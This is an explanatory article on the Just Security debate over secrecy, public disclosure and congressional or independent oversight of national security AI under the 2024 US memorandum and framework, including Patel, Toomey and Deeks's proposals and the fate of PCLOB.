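# Just Security's debate over secrecy and accountability in the US national security memorandum on AI

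## What the memorandum and framework required, and who was to be told

On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden's White House published two documents on artificial intelligence in American defence, intelligence and related work. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), numbered NSM-25 ("the memorandum"), set policy and gave departments orders. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) ("the framework") contained the detailed rules. Neither is still in force, because President Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

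Just Security, an online forum on national security law and policy, had hosted a debate about these rules since December 2023, when officials were still drafting them. Its contributors mostly accepted that agencies must keep some uses of AI secret. They disagreed about how much the public, Congress and outside reviewers should learn, and who should check what stays hidden. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, named the problem in *The Double Black Box* (2024). The algorithms are hard to explain, and the agencies run them inside operations that are already secret. Deeks argued that this makes it even harder to find out whether a secret programme is lawful, because nobody can easily tell whether the AI tool inside it complies with the law.

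### Two sets of rules

The separation of ordinary from national security AI goes back to Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register 2023). In it, he told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, to write rules for the government's own use of AI. He exempted AI that forms part of a "national security system", a statutory term for government information systems that serve intelligence, military or related purposes, and gave officials 270 days to propose a separate memorandum for those systems.

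OMB finished its half first, publishing *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) on 28 March 2024. On this ordinary track, an agency had to list its uses of AI at least once a year, send the list to OMB and post a public version on its website. It also had to mark the uses that affected people's rights or safety and explain how it was managing the risks. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to list individual uses, even for systems with no national security function, although Defense still had to publish aggregate figures. Trump's OMB kept the annual inventories when it replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

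Two civil liberties lawyers had objected to the split before either set of rules was final. Faiza Patel directs the liberty and national security programme at the Brennan Center, and Patrick Toomey is deputy director of the American Civil Liberties Union's National Security Project. In *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* (2023), they called the "two-tiered approach" a mistake. They worried more about systems used on people inside the United States, such as facial recognition, social media monitoring and the risk scoring of travellers, than about weapons overseas. Agencies that ran such systems under a national security label would escape the ordinary duties to test them in real conditions, have them independently evaluated, reduce discrimination and offer recourse to people harmed.

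Patel and Toomey drew their examples from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the FBI. DHS's Automated Targeting System uses secret algorithms to pick out travellers for closer scrutiny. The department had also signed a $3.4 million contract for algorithms to score social media accounts for "pro-terrorist" sympathies. In 2017 its inspector general faulted it for running five social media monitoring pilots without measuring whether they worked. The FBI had contracted with Clearview AI, which builds a facial recognition database from photographs it scrapes without consent. The two lawyers wanted one baseline for the whole government, with narrow, public exceptions where a specific security need justified them.

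The reach of the objection depended on which of these programmes counted as national security systems, and outsiders could not settle that. Patel and Toomey wrote in *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the limits of the definition were unclear in practice. Members of the public had raised the same point with OMB, which summarised their comments in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Some feared that an agency could exempt a law enforcement or immigration system by citing a trivial security purpose. Others asked what would happen to systems that did both kinds of work. OMB replied that the executive order required the exemption and that federal law limits when an agency may apply the label. This is a fair answer about the law, but it does not explain how anyone outside government would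 notice a wrong label.

### How the two documents divided the work

The memorandum covered much more than oversight. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes it as nearly 40 pages long, with much of it about keeping the American lead in the most advanced general-purpose models through visas for skilled engineers, electricity for data centres and protection against espionage. Part of the policy was in a classified annex and so was secret from the start. The framework had a narrower purpose but covered all AI in national security systems, including older and simpler tools.

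The memorandum's rules bound every intelligence agency, and any other agency whenever it used AI in a national security system. They did not cover the Executive Office of the President, where the national security adviser works.

The framework had four parts, which Allen and Goldston summarise as restrictions on use, minimum safeguards, cataloguing and monitoring, and training and accountability. It also created or confirmed several posts. Each agency needed a Chief AI Officer to promote AI and manage its risks, and a governance board of senior officials under that officer or the officer's nominee. Each also needed officials who oversaw privacy, civil liberties, transparency and safety and reported to the agency's head or principal deputy.

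Only a president could change the memorandum, but the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, a group of senior officials just below cabinet rank, could change the framework at a meeting. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, thought this was a good tactic because the rules could be updated as the technology changed. Biden's memorandum did set a minimum for any version of the framework, including the Chief AI Officers, a list of prohibited uses, safeguards for high-impact AI and an annual inventory for the national security adviser. That minimum did not include public waiver totals, public lists of the categories that agencies added, or public reports by oversight officials. Those were only in the framework, along with a general instruction to be as transparent as was "practicable and appropriate", so the deputies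 could have dropped them without the president's signature.

### The October 2024 symposium

Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, published on 25 October 2024, collected reactions from ten people, including Venkatasubramanian. Deeks, Brianna Rosen, Patel and Toomey wrote most directly about secrecy and accountability. Deeks had been a White House associate counsel and deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council. Rosen, a senior fellow at Just Security and a fellow at the University of Oxford, had also worked at the council.

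The rest mostly took up other matters. Thompson Chengeta, an international lawyer at Liverpool John Moores University, asked for binding treaties on military AI. Keith Dear of Fujitsu, once an adviser to the British prime minister, wrote about how dependent America's allies might become. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security wrote about competition with China in poorer countries. Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, counted the document's appeals to human rights and democratic values and suspected that they softened a plan to expand surveillance and military power. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, was more wary of restrictions than the civil liberties lawyers. He accepted a need for responsible use but warned that lists of restricted uses could hold back valuable ones, and he asked for continuous review.

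The contributors were not all commenting on the same texts. Patel, Toomey and Venkatasubramanian discuss the framework's wording. Deeks and Rosen write of the framework as still to come, and Deeks offers advice to the people who would be "developing" it, although the White House had published it the day before. Deeks observes that agencies had no duty to report to Congress, and Rosen that there was no mandatory outside board. Both remarks concern the memorandum, so the framework needs to be checked separately.

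### Prohibited and high-impact uses

The framework prohibited nine uses of AI. For example, an agency could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It could not let AI make the final determination of a person's immigration status. It also could not use AI to infer someone's emotional state unless it had a "lawful and justified reason", such as supporting the health of government staff who had consented.

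Agencies could use a second category, high-impact AI, under certain conditions. It covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to security, rights or safety. Agencies had to check each existing or planned use against that definition, and the framework listed seven activities that they were to presume met it. One was tracking people in real time from biometric data alone, for military or police action. Another was classifying a person as a known or suspected terrorist where the label could affect that person's liberty, job or right to enter the country. Autonomous weapons fell under a separate Defense Department directive.

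The two lists cover some of the same subjects. AI could not decide an immigration case, but it could significantly influence the decision if the agency applied the safeguards. Similarly, an agency could circulate intelligence analysis that came from AI alone as long as it warned readers, and the use then counted as high-impact.

The framework's seven presumptions also included OMB's list of activities that affect rights or safety, whenever those activities took place in the United States, affected US persons or bore on immigration. Patel noted that this covered facial recognition and social media monitoring, and judged the safeguards broadly similar to OMB's. So the 2023 fear that national security systems would get much weaker written protections proved only partly right.

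The first prohibition barred agencies from using AI to profile, target or track people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights such as free speech. Patel objected that agencies can typically point to some other factor. Toomey made the same criticism, citing long experience with DHS and FBI intelligence work, where officials had got round similar limits by naming an additional purpose, however vague. On this reading, the ban would not cover an agency that tracked a protest organiser because of their speeches but also cited their travel.

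The framework was a day old, so neither lawyer could point to a case under it, and they relied on the agencies' record under comparable rules. The framework's wording does support them, though. A programme with mixed motives was not on the prohibited list. It might still have been high-impact because of the risk to civil liberties, but the agency's own officials decided whether it was, and the programme could go ahead with safeguards.

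The framework required an agency to write an assessment before using high-impact AI. The assessment had to set out the system's purpose, its likely failures and the quality of its data, and show why AI suited the task better than the alternatives. The agency could not use the system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. It also had to test the system in realistic conditions, look for unlawful discrimination, train the operators, keep a human accountable for decisions and monitor the system once it was in use. Agencies had 180 days to begin, until April 2025, three months after Biden left office. A Chief AI Officer could waive any of these practices for a particular application, for up to a year at a time.

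### Who received what

All this work was to generate a good deal of paper. The memorandum and the framework sent it to different readers:

| Document | Who produced it | Who received it | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual inventory of high-impact AI | Each covered agency | National security adviser | No public version required |
| Annual implementation report | Four departments, the Director of National Intelligence, the UN mission and the aid agency USAID | The president, through the national security adviser | No public version required |
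| Annual waiver totals | Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and other department heads | The public | The number granted and the number still active |
| Prohibited and high-impact categories added by agencies | Department heads | National security adviser and the public | The list, except for any classified annex |
| Agency guidance on AI governance | Department heads | National security adviser, before issue | The text where "feasible and appropriate", except for any classified annex |
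| Oversight officials' report, at least annual | Privacy and civil liberties officers or similar officials | Head of the agency | As much as classification and other law allowed |

The first document in the table, the inventory, is the most informative. For every high-impact use, it had to describe the system, its purpose, its expected benefits, its risks and how the agency managed them. On the ordinary track, agencies posted a comparable list on their websites and OMB also required a public summary of each waiver with the reason for it, whereas the national security track guaranteed the public only a number.

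Of the remaining public documents, the added categories and agency guidance would show which rules applied, but only the oversight officials' reports could show how the rules were working. The agency's own view of what to classify limited what those reports could reveal. None of the six documents named Congress as a recipient, although some of the oversight officials' findings could reach it through privacy reports that an earlier law required.

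Patel expected the good work in the two documents to go on "almost entirely behind closed doors", and pointed to a gap that comes before any of these reports. Outsiders did not know which programmes fell under the framework and which under OMB's rules, so a reader of the published guidance could not tell whether it governed a particular airport screening system or watchlist.

The memorandum also set no baseline for telling people that AI was used in decisions about them or for offering remedies for adverse decisions, which Toomey called "a huge hole". Biden's 2023 order had listed both among the practices for OMB to consider for AI outside national security systems. The framework did provide for notice and a form of appeal, with qualifications, but only for federal employees, service members and people with a government job offer. For everyone else, it suggested that oversight officials make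 sure their agency had complaint procedures, which are of little use to a traveller who never learns that an algorithm was involved.

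## What the public should learn and what may stay secret

Patel and Toomey made the fullest case for disclosure in *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, which Just Security published while officials were still drafting the memorandum. They argued that the public needs more information about national security AI than about other AI, because the people it affects can find out so little on their own. Someone an agency watches or searches may never learn that a system singled them out, and so has little chance to correct a mistake.

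Patel and Toomey also drew on the history of surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents that revealed how much data the agency was collecting. Intelligence officials then admitted that hiding even the basic facts had badly damaged public trust, and they promised to publish more. Patel and Toomey thought national security officials were forgetting that promise with AI. *How is One of America's Biggest Spy Agencies Using AI?*, by Rather and Toomey, explained why the American Civil Liberties Union was suing to learn how the NSA uses the technology.

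### What Patel and Toomey proposed

The proposals began with the label "national security system" because it determines which rules apply. Patel and Toomey wanted the White House to define it narrowly and publish the criteria, with examples of what did and did not qualify. They thought this mattered most for the FBI and DHS, whose work mixes law enforcement, immigration and border security. Each agency would list the AI systems it believed qualified and record its reasons. OMB would check unclassified systems, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would check classified intelligence systems, and the Defense Department would check classified military systems. Any system that failed the check would come under OMB's ordinary rules. These checks would have given the government a way to catch wrong labels, although two of the three reviewers were national security bodies.

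For each system on the lists, an agency would have to describe how the system relied on AI, what data it learned from, its inputs and outputs, how staff worked with it, and what risks it created for civil rights. The agency would also have to state what it had designed the system to do and what anyone in government actually used it for. A reader could then see, for example, whether immigration officers were using a tool built for counterterrorism.

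For unclassified AI systems, agencies would have to publish their inventories, impact assessments, studies of whether the systems worked, policies and legal memoranda. For classified systems, they would have to put the same documents through declassification review. This requires officials to read each document and decide what they can release, but it does not guarantee that they will release anything. If the redactions would make a document unintelligible, the agency would write an unclassified summary instead.

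Each agency would also publish an annual report on its national security AI, covering the decisions it made with these systems, their error rates and thresholds, the data they used, and who had access. If a system affected the rights or safety of people in the United States, the agency would add statistics on the kind and scale of the effects.

Patel and Toomey acknowledged that some of their proposals might go further than OMB's rules for ordinary agencies, but justified this by how severely these systems can affect people. In a letter on the Brennan Center's website, twelve organisations and three individual experts asked the White House to disclose which systems the memorandum covered, how those systems used AI and what safeguards applied. Like Patel and Toomey, they asked for declassification review and unclassified summaries.

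### Precedents in surveillance law

The government already did some of this for surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules mostly in secret on spying under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence must review certain significant court opinions and release as much of them as practicable. According to Patel and Toomey, a released opinion typically describes the surveillance, reports any violations of the rules and analyses whether the activity is lawful. Officials black out some operational details, but in many cases they have been able to release such details.

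This precedent is good evidence that agencies can review secret documents for release without abandoning the programmes they describe. It is weaker evidence about how much the public would learn from reviews of AI documents. Surveillance opinions come from judges, who may criticise the agency, whereas agencies write their own AI impact assessments. Staff might also write these assessments more cautiously if they expect outsiders to read them one day.

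Patel and Toomey modeled the yearly statistics on the intelligence director's annual transparency report, which gives the number of orders under the surveillance act and the number of people affected by certain FBI, NSA and CIA activities. The effects of an AI system are harder to count than court orders, because a system might score millions of people and change how officials treat only a few thousand of them. An agency would first have to decide who counted as affected, and Patel and Toomey did not suggest a definition.

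The FBI and DHS also publish privacy impact assessments, which explain how a system handles personal information. Both had issued them for biometric systems that rely on AI, including the FBI's facial recognition programmes. But Patel and Toomey found that agencies often published these documents years after a system came into use, and skipped notices for new capabilities on the theory that an older notice covered them. They also found that readers could not easily see how several systems worked together, because most documents described only one.

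Their most telling example is the FBI's Threat Intake Processing System, which uses AI to process and score tips from phone calls, electronic leads and social media posts. The FBI published an assessment of the system but omitted the most relevant fact, that it uses AI. This is a good reason to specify what a disclosure must contain, as the two lawyers did for inventories and annual reports.

### The case for secrecy

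None of the ten contributors to Just Security's symposium defended operational secrecy as such. The closest thing to an official case for it is in the memorandum, where the White House qualified its general call for transparency with the words "while protecting classified or controlled information". The White House also listed "lack of transparency" as a risk, because the need to protect such information might keep the public from learning how agencies use AI. It took that need as given and did not explain which facts about an AI system would do damage if disclosed.

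A common reason for secrecy is that disclosure can expose sources and methods, the people and techniques an agency uses to get information. For this reason, the framework limited what privacy officials could report about waivers. A full description of an AI tool's data could reveal, for instance, that an agency had access to a particular foreign network.

The memorandum also raised a newer concern about declassification. According to the memorandum, AI systems have shown that they can draw previously inaccessible insights from redacted and anonymised data. The White House told the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies to consider the implications for their declassification decisions. If AI can infer redacted text, releasing a redacted document is riskier than it used to be. Patel and Toomey, who wrote before the memorandum came out, did not discuss this problem. Their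 unclassified summaries might reduce the risk more than redactions would, since an official who writes a summary from scratch can leave out the surrounding text that makes a guess possible.

A second worry is that disclosure helps adversaries evade or manipulate a system. The memorandum warned that foreign states and other malicious actors might undermine the accuracy of AI systems or try to extract sensitive information from them. It listed these as risks of using AI and did not claim that public reporting would make them worse, but that is a natural inference, because a traveller who knows which patterns raise a risk score can avoid them.

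The strength of this objection depends on what an agency publishes. Knowing only that a system exists, or what legal authority it operates under, would probably not be enough to beat it. Knowing its inputs and the score at which it flags someone would help much more. The annual reports Patel and Toomey proposed would include data inputs and thresholds, so this part of their proposal is the most exposed to the objection. They accepted that agencies might withhold operational details but did not explain how that exception would apply to the reports.

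Nobody in the symposium raised the possible objection that disclosure slows the adoption of useful tools. Pugh came closest when he warned that China would not respect American limits and that the United States should be careful not to restrict its own efforts too much, but he was talking about limits on what AI may do. An agency can publish a good deal about a tool without using it any less. Writing and reviewing reports would take staff time, though no contributor estimated how much.

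Secrecy can also slow the adoption of AI. The memorandum told the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to consider "challenges associated with classification and compartmentalization" when revising their policies to make better use of AI. Compartmentalization means restricting information even among people with security clearances. Patel and Toomey likewise observed that overclassification hinders sharing important information within government.

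### Where the line would fall

The critics accepted some secrecy. Patel and Toomey allowed for narrow exceptions in their 2023 article for Just Security, and in the later one they agreed that classification might keep the public from learning how particular defence and foreign intelligence systems operate. They did not think this justified hiding a system's existence, general rules, legal basis or effects, particularly when it affected people in the United States.

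Patel and Toomey's standard was worded much like the government's. They wanted agencies to declassify key facts "to the greatest extent practicable", and the memorandum called for as much transparency as was practicable and appropriate. The difference was in procedure. Under their proposal, an agency would have to review a specified set of documents and release what it could. The memorandum's general wording left each agency to judge what was appropriate, without requiring it to review any particular document.

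The two lawyers' line between public and secret information is also unclear in places. They wanted agencies to declassify key facts about a system's "functioning" but would let them withhold details of its operation. Presumably, agencies would disclose that a tool ranks travellers by risk but could keep the exact formula secret. A list of the databases that the tool uses could fall on either side.

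### What the framework made public

The White House published the framework, so the public can read the general rules, including the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses. This gave the critics part of what they had asked for, but they got much less information about the existence, legal basis and effects of particular systems.

The framework relied on the existing statutory definition and applied to AI only "when it is being used as a component" of a national security system, so coverage depended on the use as well as the product. The same face-matching software could apparently fall under OMB's rules in one office and under the framework in another.

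Patel and Toomey had wanted inventories of every national security system that used AI. The framework required inventories only of high-impact uses, and FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, pointed out that agencies did not have to publish them. Nor did agencies have to publish their impact assessments or review them for declassification. They therefore had to record much of the information the two lawyers wanted to see, but could keep all of it secret.

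Privacy and civil liberties officials had to include the scope and justification of every waiver in their annual reports, a provision Patel called potentially important. But she was waiting to see how much would be made public. Past reports had often been "sanitized" and thin, perhaps because agency leaders vetted them, and she feared that officials would interpret the protection for sources and methods too broadly.

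The Atlantic Council, a think tank, gave a more favourable verdict. Its Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) asked ten experts to annotate the memorandum. DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* praised the unclassified reports and the role for privacy and civil liberties officials as a strong step towards accountability and public trust. It also criticised the term "national security systems" as too broad and warned that agencies might apply it inconsistently.

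Patel and Toomey were two of the ten experts, so this praise should not be read as a reply to Patel. The summary does not attribute its judgements to individuals, so we can't tell whether either of them shared the praise. It is compatible with Patel's concern, because a duty to report is better than no duty but can still produce a report with little in it. The FBI did not mention AI in its assessment of the tips system, which suggests that Patel had reason to worry.

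### Telling the people affected

Publishing a report is different from telling a person that a machine had a part in a decision about them. Statistics might reveal that a system wrongly flagged 10,000 people without informing any of them that they were on the list, and a letter to one of them would not show the public how often the system failed. Patel and Toomey's transparency proposals were about informing the public, while Toomey's complaint about notice and redress in the symposium was about individuals. He accepted that the content and timing of a notice might depend on the context, but not that the duty to give one should "disappear entirely" because national security was involved.

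The framework's rule on notifying the government's own staff gives this argument some support. According to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an online copy of the framework, the rule covered adverse decisions about access to classified information, among others. If an agency can tell someone that AI contributed to the loss of a security clearance, notice is sometimes compatible with secret work.

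People who lose a clearance and travellers whom officials turn away at the border already know that an agency was examining them, so telling them that AI was involved reveals fairly little. But notifying someone under covert surveillance would reveal the investigation itself, which limits the comparison. Toomey's point about timing may be an answer, since an agency could wait until the surveillance was over to give notice, but he did not work out the details.

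A footnote in the framework also ruled out any right or benefit that a person could enforce against the government in court. A federal employee who received no notice could complain within the agency or rely on some other law, but could not sue under the framework.

### A watchlist tool as an example

Suppose that an intelligence office in DHS runs a classified AI tool that scores travellers from 0 to 100 for possible links to terrorism, using travel records, tips and social media posts. Analysts examine everyone who scores above 80 and decide whom to propose for a watchlist. The framework would presume that this use was high-impact, because the score significantly influences whether officials class someone as a suspected terrorist. The office would have to assess the tool, test it and list it in the inventory. Outsiders would learn the following:

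| What an outsider might ask | Patel and Toomey's proposal | The framework |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool exist? | Probably, after the agency reviewed its inventory entry for release | No duty to say |
| Which rules apply to it? | Public criteria and examples, plus agency policies after review | The general rules, with nothing to connect them to this tool |
| Why does the agency think it is lawful? | Legal memoranda after review, or an unclassified summary | No duty to say |
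| What data does it use? | Broad categories, unless the agency withheld them as operational detail | No duty to say |
| How often is it wrong? | Error rates in an annual report | No duty to say |
| How many people in the United States does it affect? | Annual statistics | No duty to say |
| Has the agency waived any safeguards? | Not covered | A published total that did not name the tool, and perhaps more in the privacy officials' report |
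| Did it score me? | Not covered | Notice only for federal personnel and people with job offers, after an adverse employment decision |

The proposal would give outsiders more information on most of these questions, although the agency would still make the redactions. The framework provided for more disclosure about waivers, which the transparency article did not discuss.

A hypothetical example helps explain why Patel and Toomey wanted both error rates and the number of people affected. Suppose the tool scores a million travellers, of whom 100 are real threats. It catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That 1% amounts to 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one in 100 people the tool flags is a threat. People might overestimate the tool's accuracy if they saw only the error rate, or the number of real threats if they saw only the total of 10,089 flagged travellers.

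Some of these details are more dangerous to disclose than others. The public can learn a great deal about the burden on innocent travellers from the number of false alarms, while a terrorist would learn almost nothing from it about how to avoid detection. There is a better case for hiding that the tool misses one real threat in ten, since a group planning an attack could use that rate to judge its chances. The cutoff of 80 and the signals that raise a score would help such a group most, and an agency could withhold them and still publish the number of false alarms.

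None of these figures would help a particular traveller among the 9,999. If a DHS employee lost a security clearance because the same tool wrongly marked them as a threat, the framework would generally require the department to disclose that AI had informed the decision. Neither the framework nor the transparency article's proposals would require the department to tell the traveller anything.

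## Whether Congress or an independent board should check the agencies

People may never learn that a secret system flagged them, so someone with access to it has to look for mistakes on their behalf. Deeks looked first to Congress for this. Patel and Toomey wanted an independent body with its own technical staff, and Rosen also asked for an outside board.

### Why Deeks wanted outsiders involved

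In a July 2025 interview with Lawfare, a website on national security law, Deeks explained that the "double black box", her name for opaque algorithms inside secret operations, shuts out many officials as well as the public. For example, a Justice Department lawyer cleared for a case about nuclear secrets will not be cleared for an unrelated counterterrorism operation.

Deeks argued in her Just Security article that the combination makes it harder to spot unlawful acts, judge whether officials are competent, work out who is responsible for a mistake, and make anyone justify a decision. Suppose a congressional committee investigates an air strike on the wrong building. It would have to find out whether an analyst relied on software, why the software picked that building, and whether the analyst, the agency or the contractor that trained the system was at fault. The committee might not ask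 these questions if it did not know that the military had used AI.

Deeks worried that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, even among well-meaning officials. She thought people with different jobs and ambitions were more likely to notice these problems. In the Just Security symposium, she wrote that officials working in secret should justify their decisions to "actors who are somewhat removed from the fray". She thought this would also reassure the public, even though they would not hear the justifications.

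### Deeks's remedies

She mainly proposes a statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the law on covert action. A covert action is an operation to influence events abroad in which the United States hides its role. The president must approve each one in a formal "finding" and notify Congress. Lawmakers introduced the procedure because they feared officials might start such operations without the president's knowledge and drag the country into a conflict. Congress cannot veto a finding, but it can question officials, hold up nominations and cut off money.

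Under an AI version, the national security agencies and their lawyers would make a recommendation, the president would approve the use, and Congress would receive notice. Deeks told Lawfare that she used "high-risk AI" primarily to mean tools that can kill people or lead to their detention. She was also concerned about cyber tools that might accidentally start a conflict. This group is much smaller than the framework's category of high-impact AI, which also included many immigration decisions and much domestic surveillance.

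If Congress could not agree on such a statute, Deeks wanted it to at least require reports on national security AI. Congress already receives reports on offensive cyber operations and on surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and presidents notify it within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. She also suggested a joint committee on AI, with a subcommittee for national security and a permanent staff who could build technical knowledge.

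Within the executive branch, Deeks wanted the National Security Council to lead an interagency review of high-impact operations, as it had for targeted killings under Presidents Obama and Biden. The published *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* did not include this. It required agencies to send the national security adviser their inventories and waivers, but it did not require the adviser's approval. A joint review would have let State Department lawyers, for instance, question a CIA plan, though all the reviewers would still have worked for the president.

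Deeks also hoped that allies and companies would apply some pressure. Allies that fight alongside American forces need to know how American systems work, and they may refuse to cooperate if they think a tool is unlawful. Technology companies know what they have built, and whistleblowers inside them could report abuses.

Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Deeks for Lawfare, doubted that any of this would reveal much about the algorithms. Officials might tell a committee that a system's error rate was low and that they could not explain a particular choice. Deeks conceded that Congress probably could not open the AI black box directly. But if committees kept asking why a system had picked one target over another, agencies would have a reason to use systems that produce explanations. Congress could also withhold money until a system was accurate enough. Withholding money seems more reliable,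 because testers can measure accuracy without understanding how a system works, while an AI system can, as Deeks pointed out, invent a plausible explanation for its output.

### What the framework would have sent to Congress

Deeks was right that the memorandum required no reports to Congress, but the framework gave Congress an indirect way to learn about waivers. It required privacy and civil liberties officers to describe each waiver in the annual reports they already had to submit under a 2007 law.

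The officers must send these reports, known as Section 803 reports, to the head of their agency, PCLOB and the "appropriate committees" of Congress, including the judiciary and intelligence committees of both chambers. A report must be unclassified as far as possible but can have a classified annex, so committee members could have read details about a waiver that the public would not see. Toomey correctly complained that neither the memorandum nor the framework mentioned PCLOB, but the board would have received the waiver details through these reports.

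The law names ten officials whose agencies must report: the attorney general, the secretaries of Defense, State, the Treasury, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, the Director of National Intelligence, and the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI. It does not name the Energy or Commerce departments, which the framework covered. PCLOB can add agencies to the list, but unless it had added the Energy Department, which maintains the nuclear arsenal, a waiver there would not have reached Congress through these reports. The six committees that the law names do not include the armed services committees, although the list is not exhaustive and the Pentagon could have included them.

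This route was much narrower than the notification Deeks had in mind. The framework guaranteed that the reports would cover waivers, but not that they would cover every high-impact use. An agency had no waiver to report if it applied all the safeguards to a dangerous system, or if it wrongly decided that its system was not high-impact. Apart from waivers, Section 803 reports mostly cover the officers' own work, such as how many reviews they did and what complaints they received, and the law directs much of that work at counterterrorism.

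The reports would also have come late. Congress first wanted them every quarter, then twice a year from 2014 and once a year from 2022. If DHS's Chief AI Officer had waived the testing requirement for the watchlist tool in January, just after the department sent its annual report, the national security adviser would have heard within three days. The committees might not have heard until the following January, when the waiver was about to expire and the tool had scored a year's worth of travellers. Under a law like the one on covert action, they would have heard around the time of approval, if the tool counted as high-risk.

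### An independent authority

Soon after OMB exempted national security systems from its rules, Patel and Toomey proposed in Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* that Congress either expand PCLOB or create a new body like it. PCLOB is a five-member board within the executive branch that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Its best-known reports covered the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' call records and Section 702, the law that allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners overseas. Patel and Toomey did not always agree with its conclusions, but they credited it with telling the public how these programmes operated and whether they worked.

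The new authority would cover all AI in national security systems, including everything that OMB had exempted. PCLOB's counterterrorism remit might not cover, for example, AI used against racial justice protesters in the name of protecting federal monuments, or in counterintelligence programmes aimed at Chinese Americans. Patel and Toomey also wanted the authority to explicitly include protecting civil rights, because PCLOB's public reports had not focused on how programmes affected minorities.

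The independent board could examine a system at any stage, from the first decision to use it to later changes. If it found the need for a system did not meaningfully outweigh the risks to people's rights, it could recommend that the agency stop using it, but the agency could refuse. Like PCLOB, the board would therefore depend on persuading officials, Congress or the public.

PCLOB can already see classified documents and question agency staff, and it can ask the attorney general to subpoena people outside the government. Patel and Toomey wanted Congress to make clear that the new authority could also see training data, test results and the models themselves. Each agency would appoint a senior official to tell the authority about every existing or proposed system, because a small body cannot investigate programmes it does not know about. The authority would also have to seek declassification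 of its own reports. The two lawyers added this duty after critics, including one of PCLOB's members, faulted the board for not trying to declassify its report on XKeyscore, an NSA programme.

Patel and Toomey acknowledged that their model, PCLOB, was weak. At the end of 2023, it had 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist. Its budget that year was $12.3 million, about 6% of what DHS's inspector general had for overseeing a single department. Since its creation in 2007, it had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-up assessments. Only the chair worked full time. Most members had left after about three years of a six-year term, and the board had often lacked a quorum. Patel and Toomey therefore wanted full-time members, experts in machine learning, and salaries high enough to compete for technical staff.

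Rosen's proposal was much briefer. She worried that intelligence agencies would both run the waiver process and judge how well they had run it, and she gave a "mandatory external oversight board" as an example of what was missing. She did not say who would sit on the board or what it could do. The word "mandatory" suggests something firmer than PCLOB, which chooses what to review.

### Where Patel and Deeks differ

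Patel reviewed Deeks's book for Lawfare in July 2025, and the two agree on much. Like Patel, Deeks suggests an expert board, possibly modelled on PCLOB, and Patel thinks reports to Congress would improve on the status quo. But in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), Patel doubts that the covert action and war powers procedures would work well for AI.

Those procedures are for reporting distinct events, such as a raid or a deployment of troops. An AI system that helps commanders on the battlefield may run all day and produce thousands of outputs, and nobody could notify Congress of each one. Lawmakers would have to choose which decisions or incidents should trigger a notice and what to ask for, such as an inventory, case studies or simulations of how the system behaves.

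This is a serious problem for a law that treats every AI-assisted decision as a separate event, but less so for one that applies to the system as a whole. The president could approve a target-selection tool for a stated purpose, and Congress could receive notice of the approval, of any new purpose and of any serious failure. Deeks writes of the president approving "uses" of AI, which could be read this way. Somebody would still have to define "new purpose" and "serious failure", and agencies would have an incentive to define both narrowly.

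Patel also asked whether members of Congress and their staff could evaluate this information if they got it. Deeks had already conceded that thin staffing, limited expertise and politics get in the way of congressional oversight. Her joint committee would address the staffing and expertise problems, but not the politics. She accepted that both parties want to stay ahead of China and that Congress might choose not to act. She still wanted to start with Congress because of its power, and she cited the precedent of the 1970s, when the Senate's Church Committee investigated the intelligence agencies' abuses and Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. By March 2026 she was predicting only small steps unless there was a major crisis, according to *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), an account of a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University.

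The two disagree most clearly about companies. Patel found it hard to see firms restraining the government while they were urging it to adopt their products and warning against regulation. As further evidence, she cited Deeks's own book, which says that companies may misrepresent how well their systems work or refuse to share their data. Patel did not make a similar case against allies. Allies are more independent than contractors, but they see only the systems the US shares with them and have little reason to ask about a tool that screens travellers at American airports.

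Patel thought a board with access to secrets was critical, but said PCLOB would need a much larger mission and budget to do the job. PCLOB had already lost most of its members by the time she wrote this.

### What happened to PCLOB

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed two of the board's Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and gave them two days to resign. They refused, and the White House fired them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Trump had nominated both in 2018. He also removed the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin. The board needs three members for a quorum, and EPIC (2025), a privacy group, reports that the removals left only one, Beth Williams, who was part-time.

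In February 2025, Williams insisted that PCLOB was still "open for business" and pointed out that it had gone without a quorum several times before (Tech Policy Press, *Watching the Watchers*).

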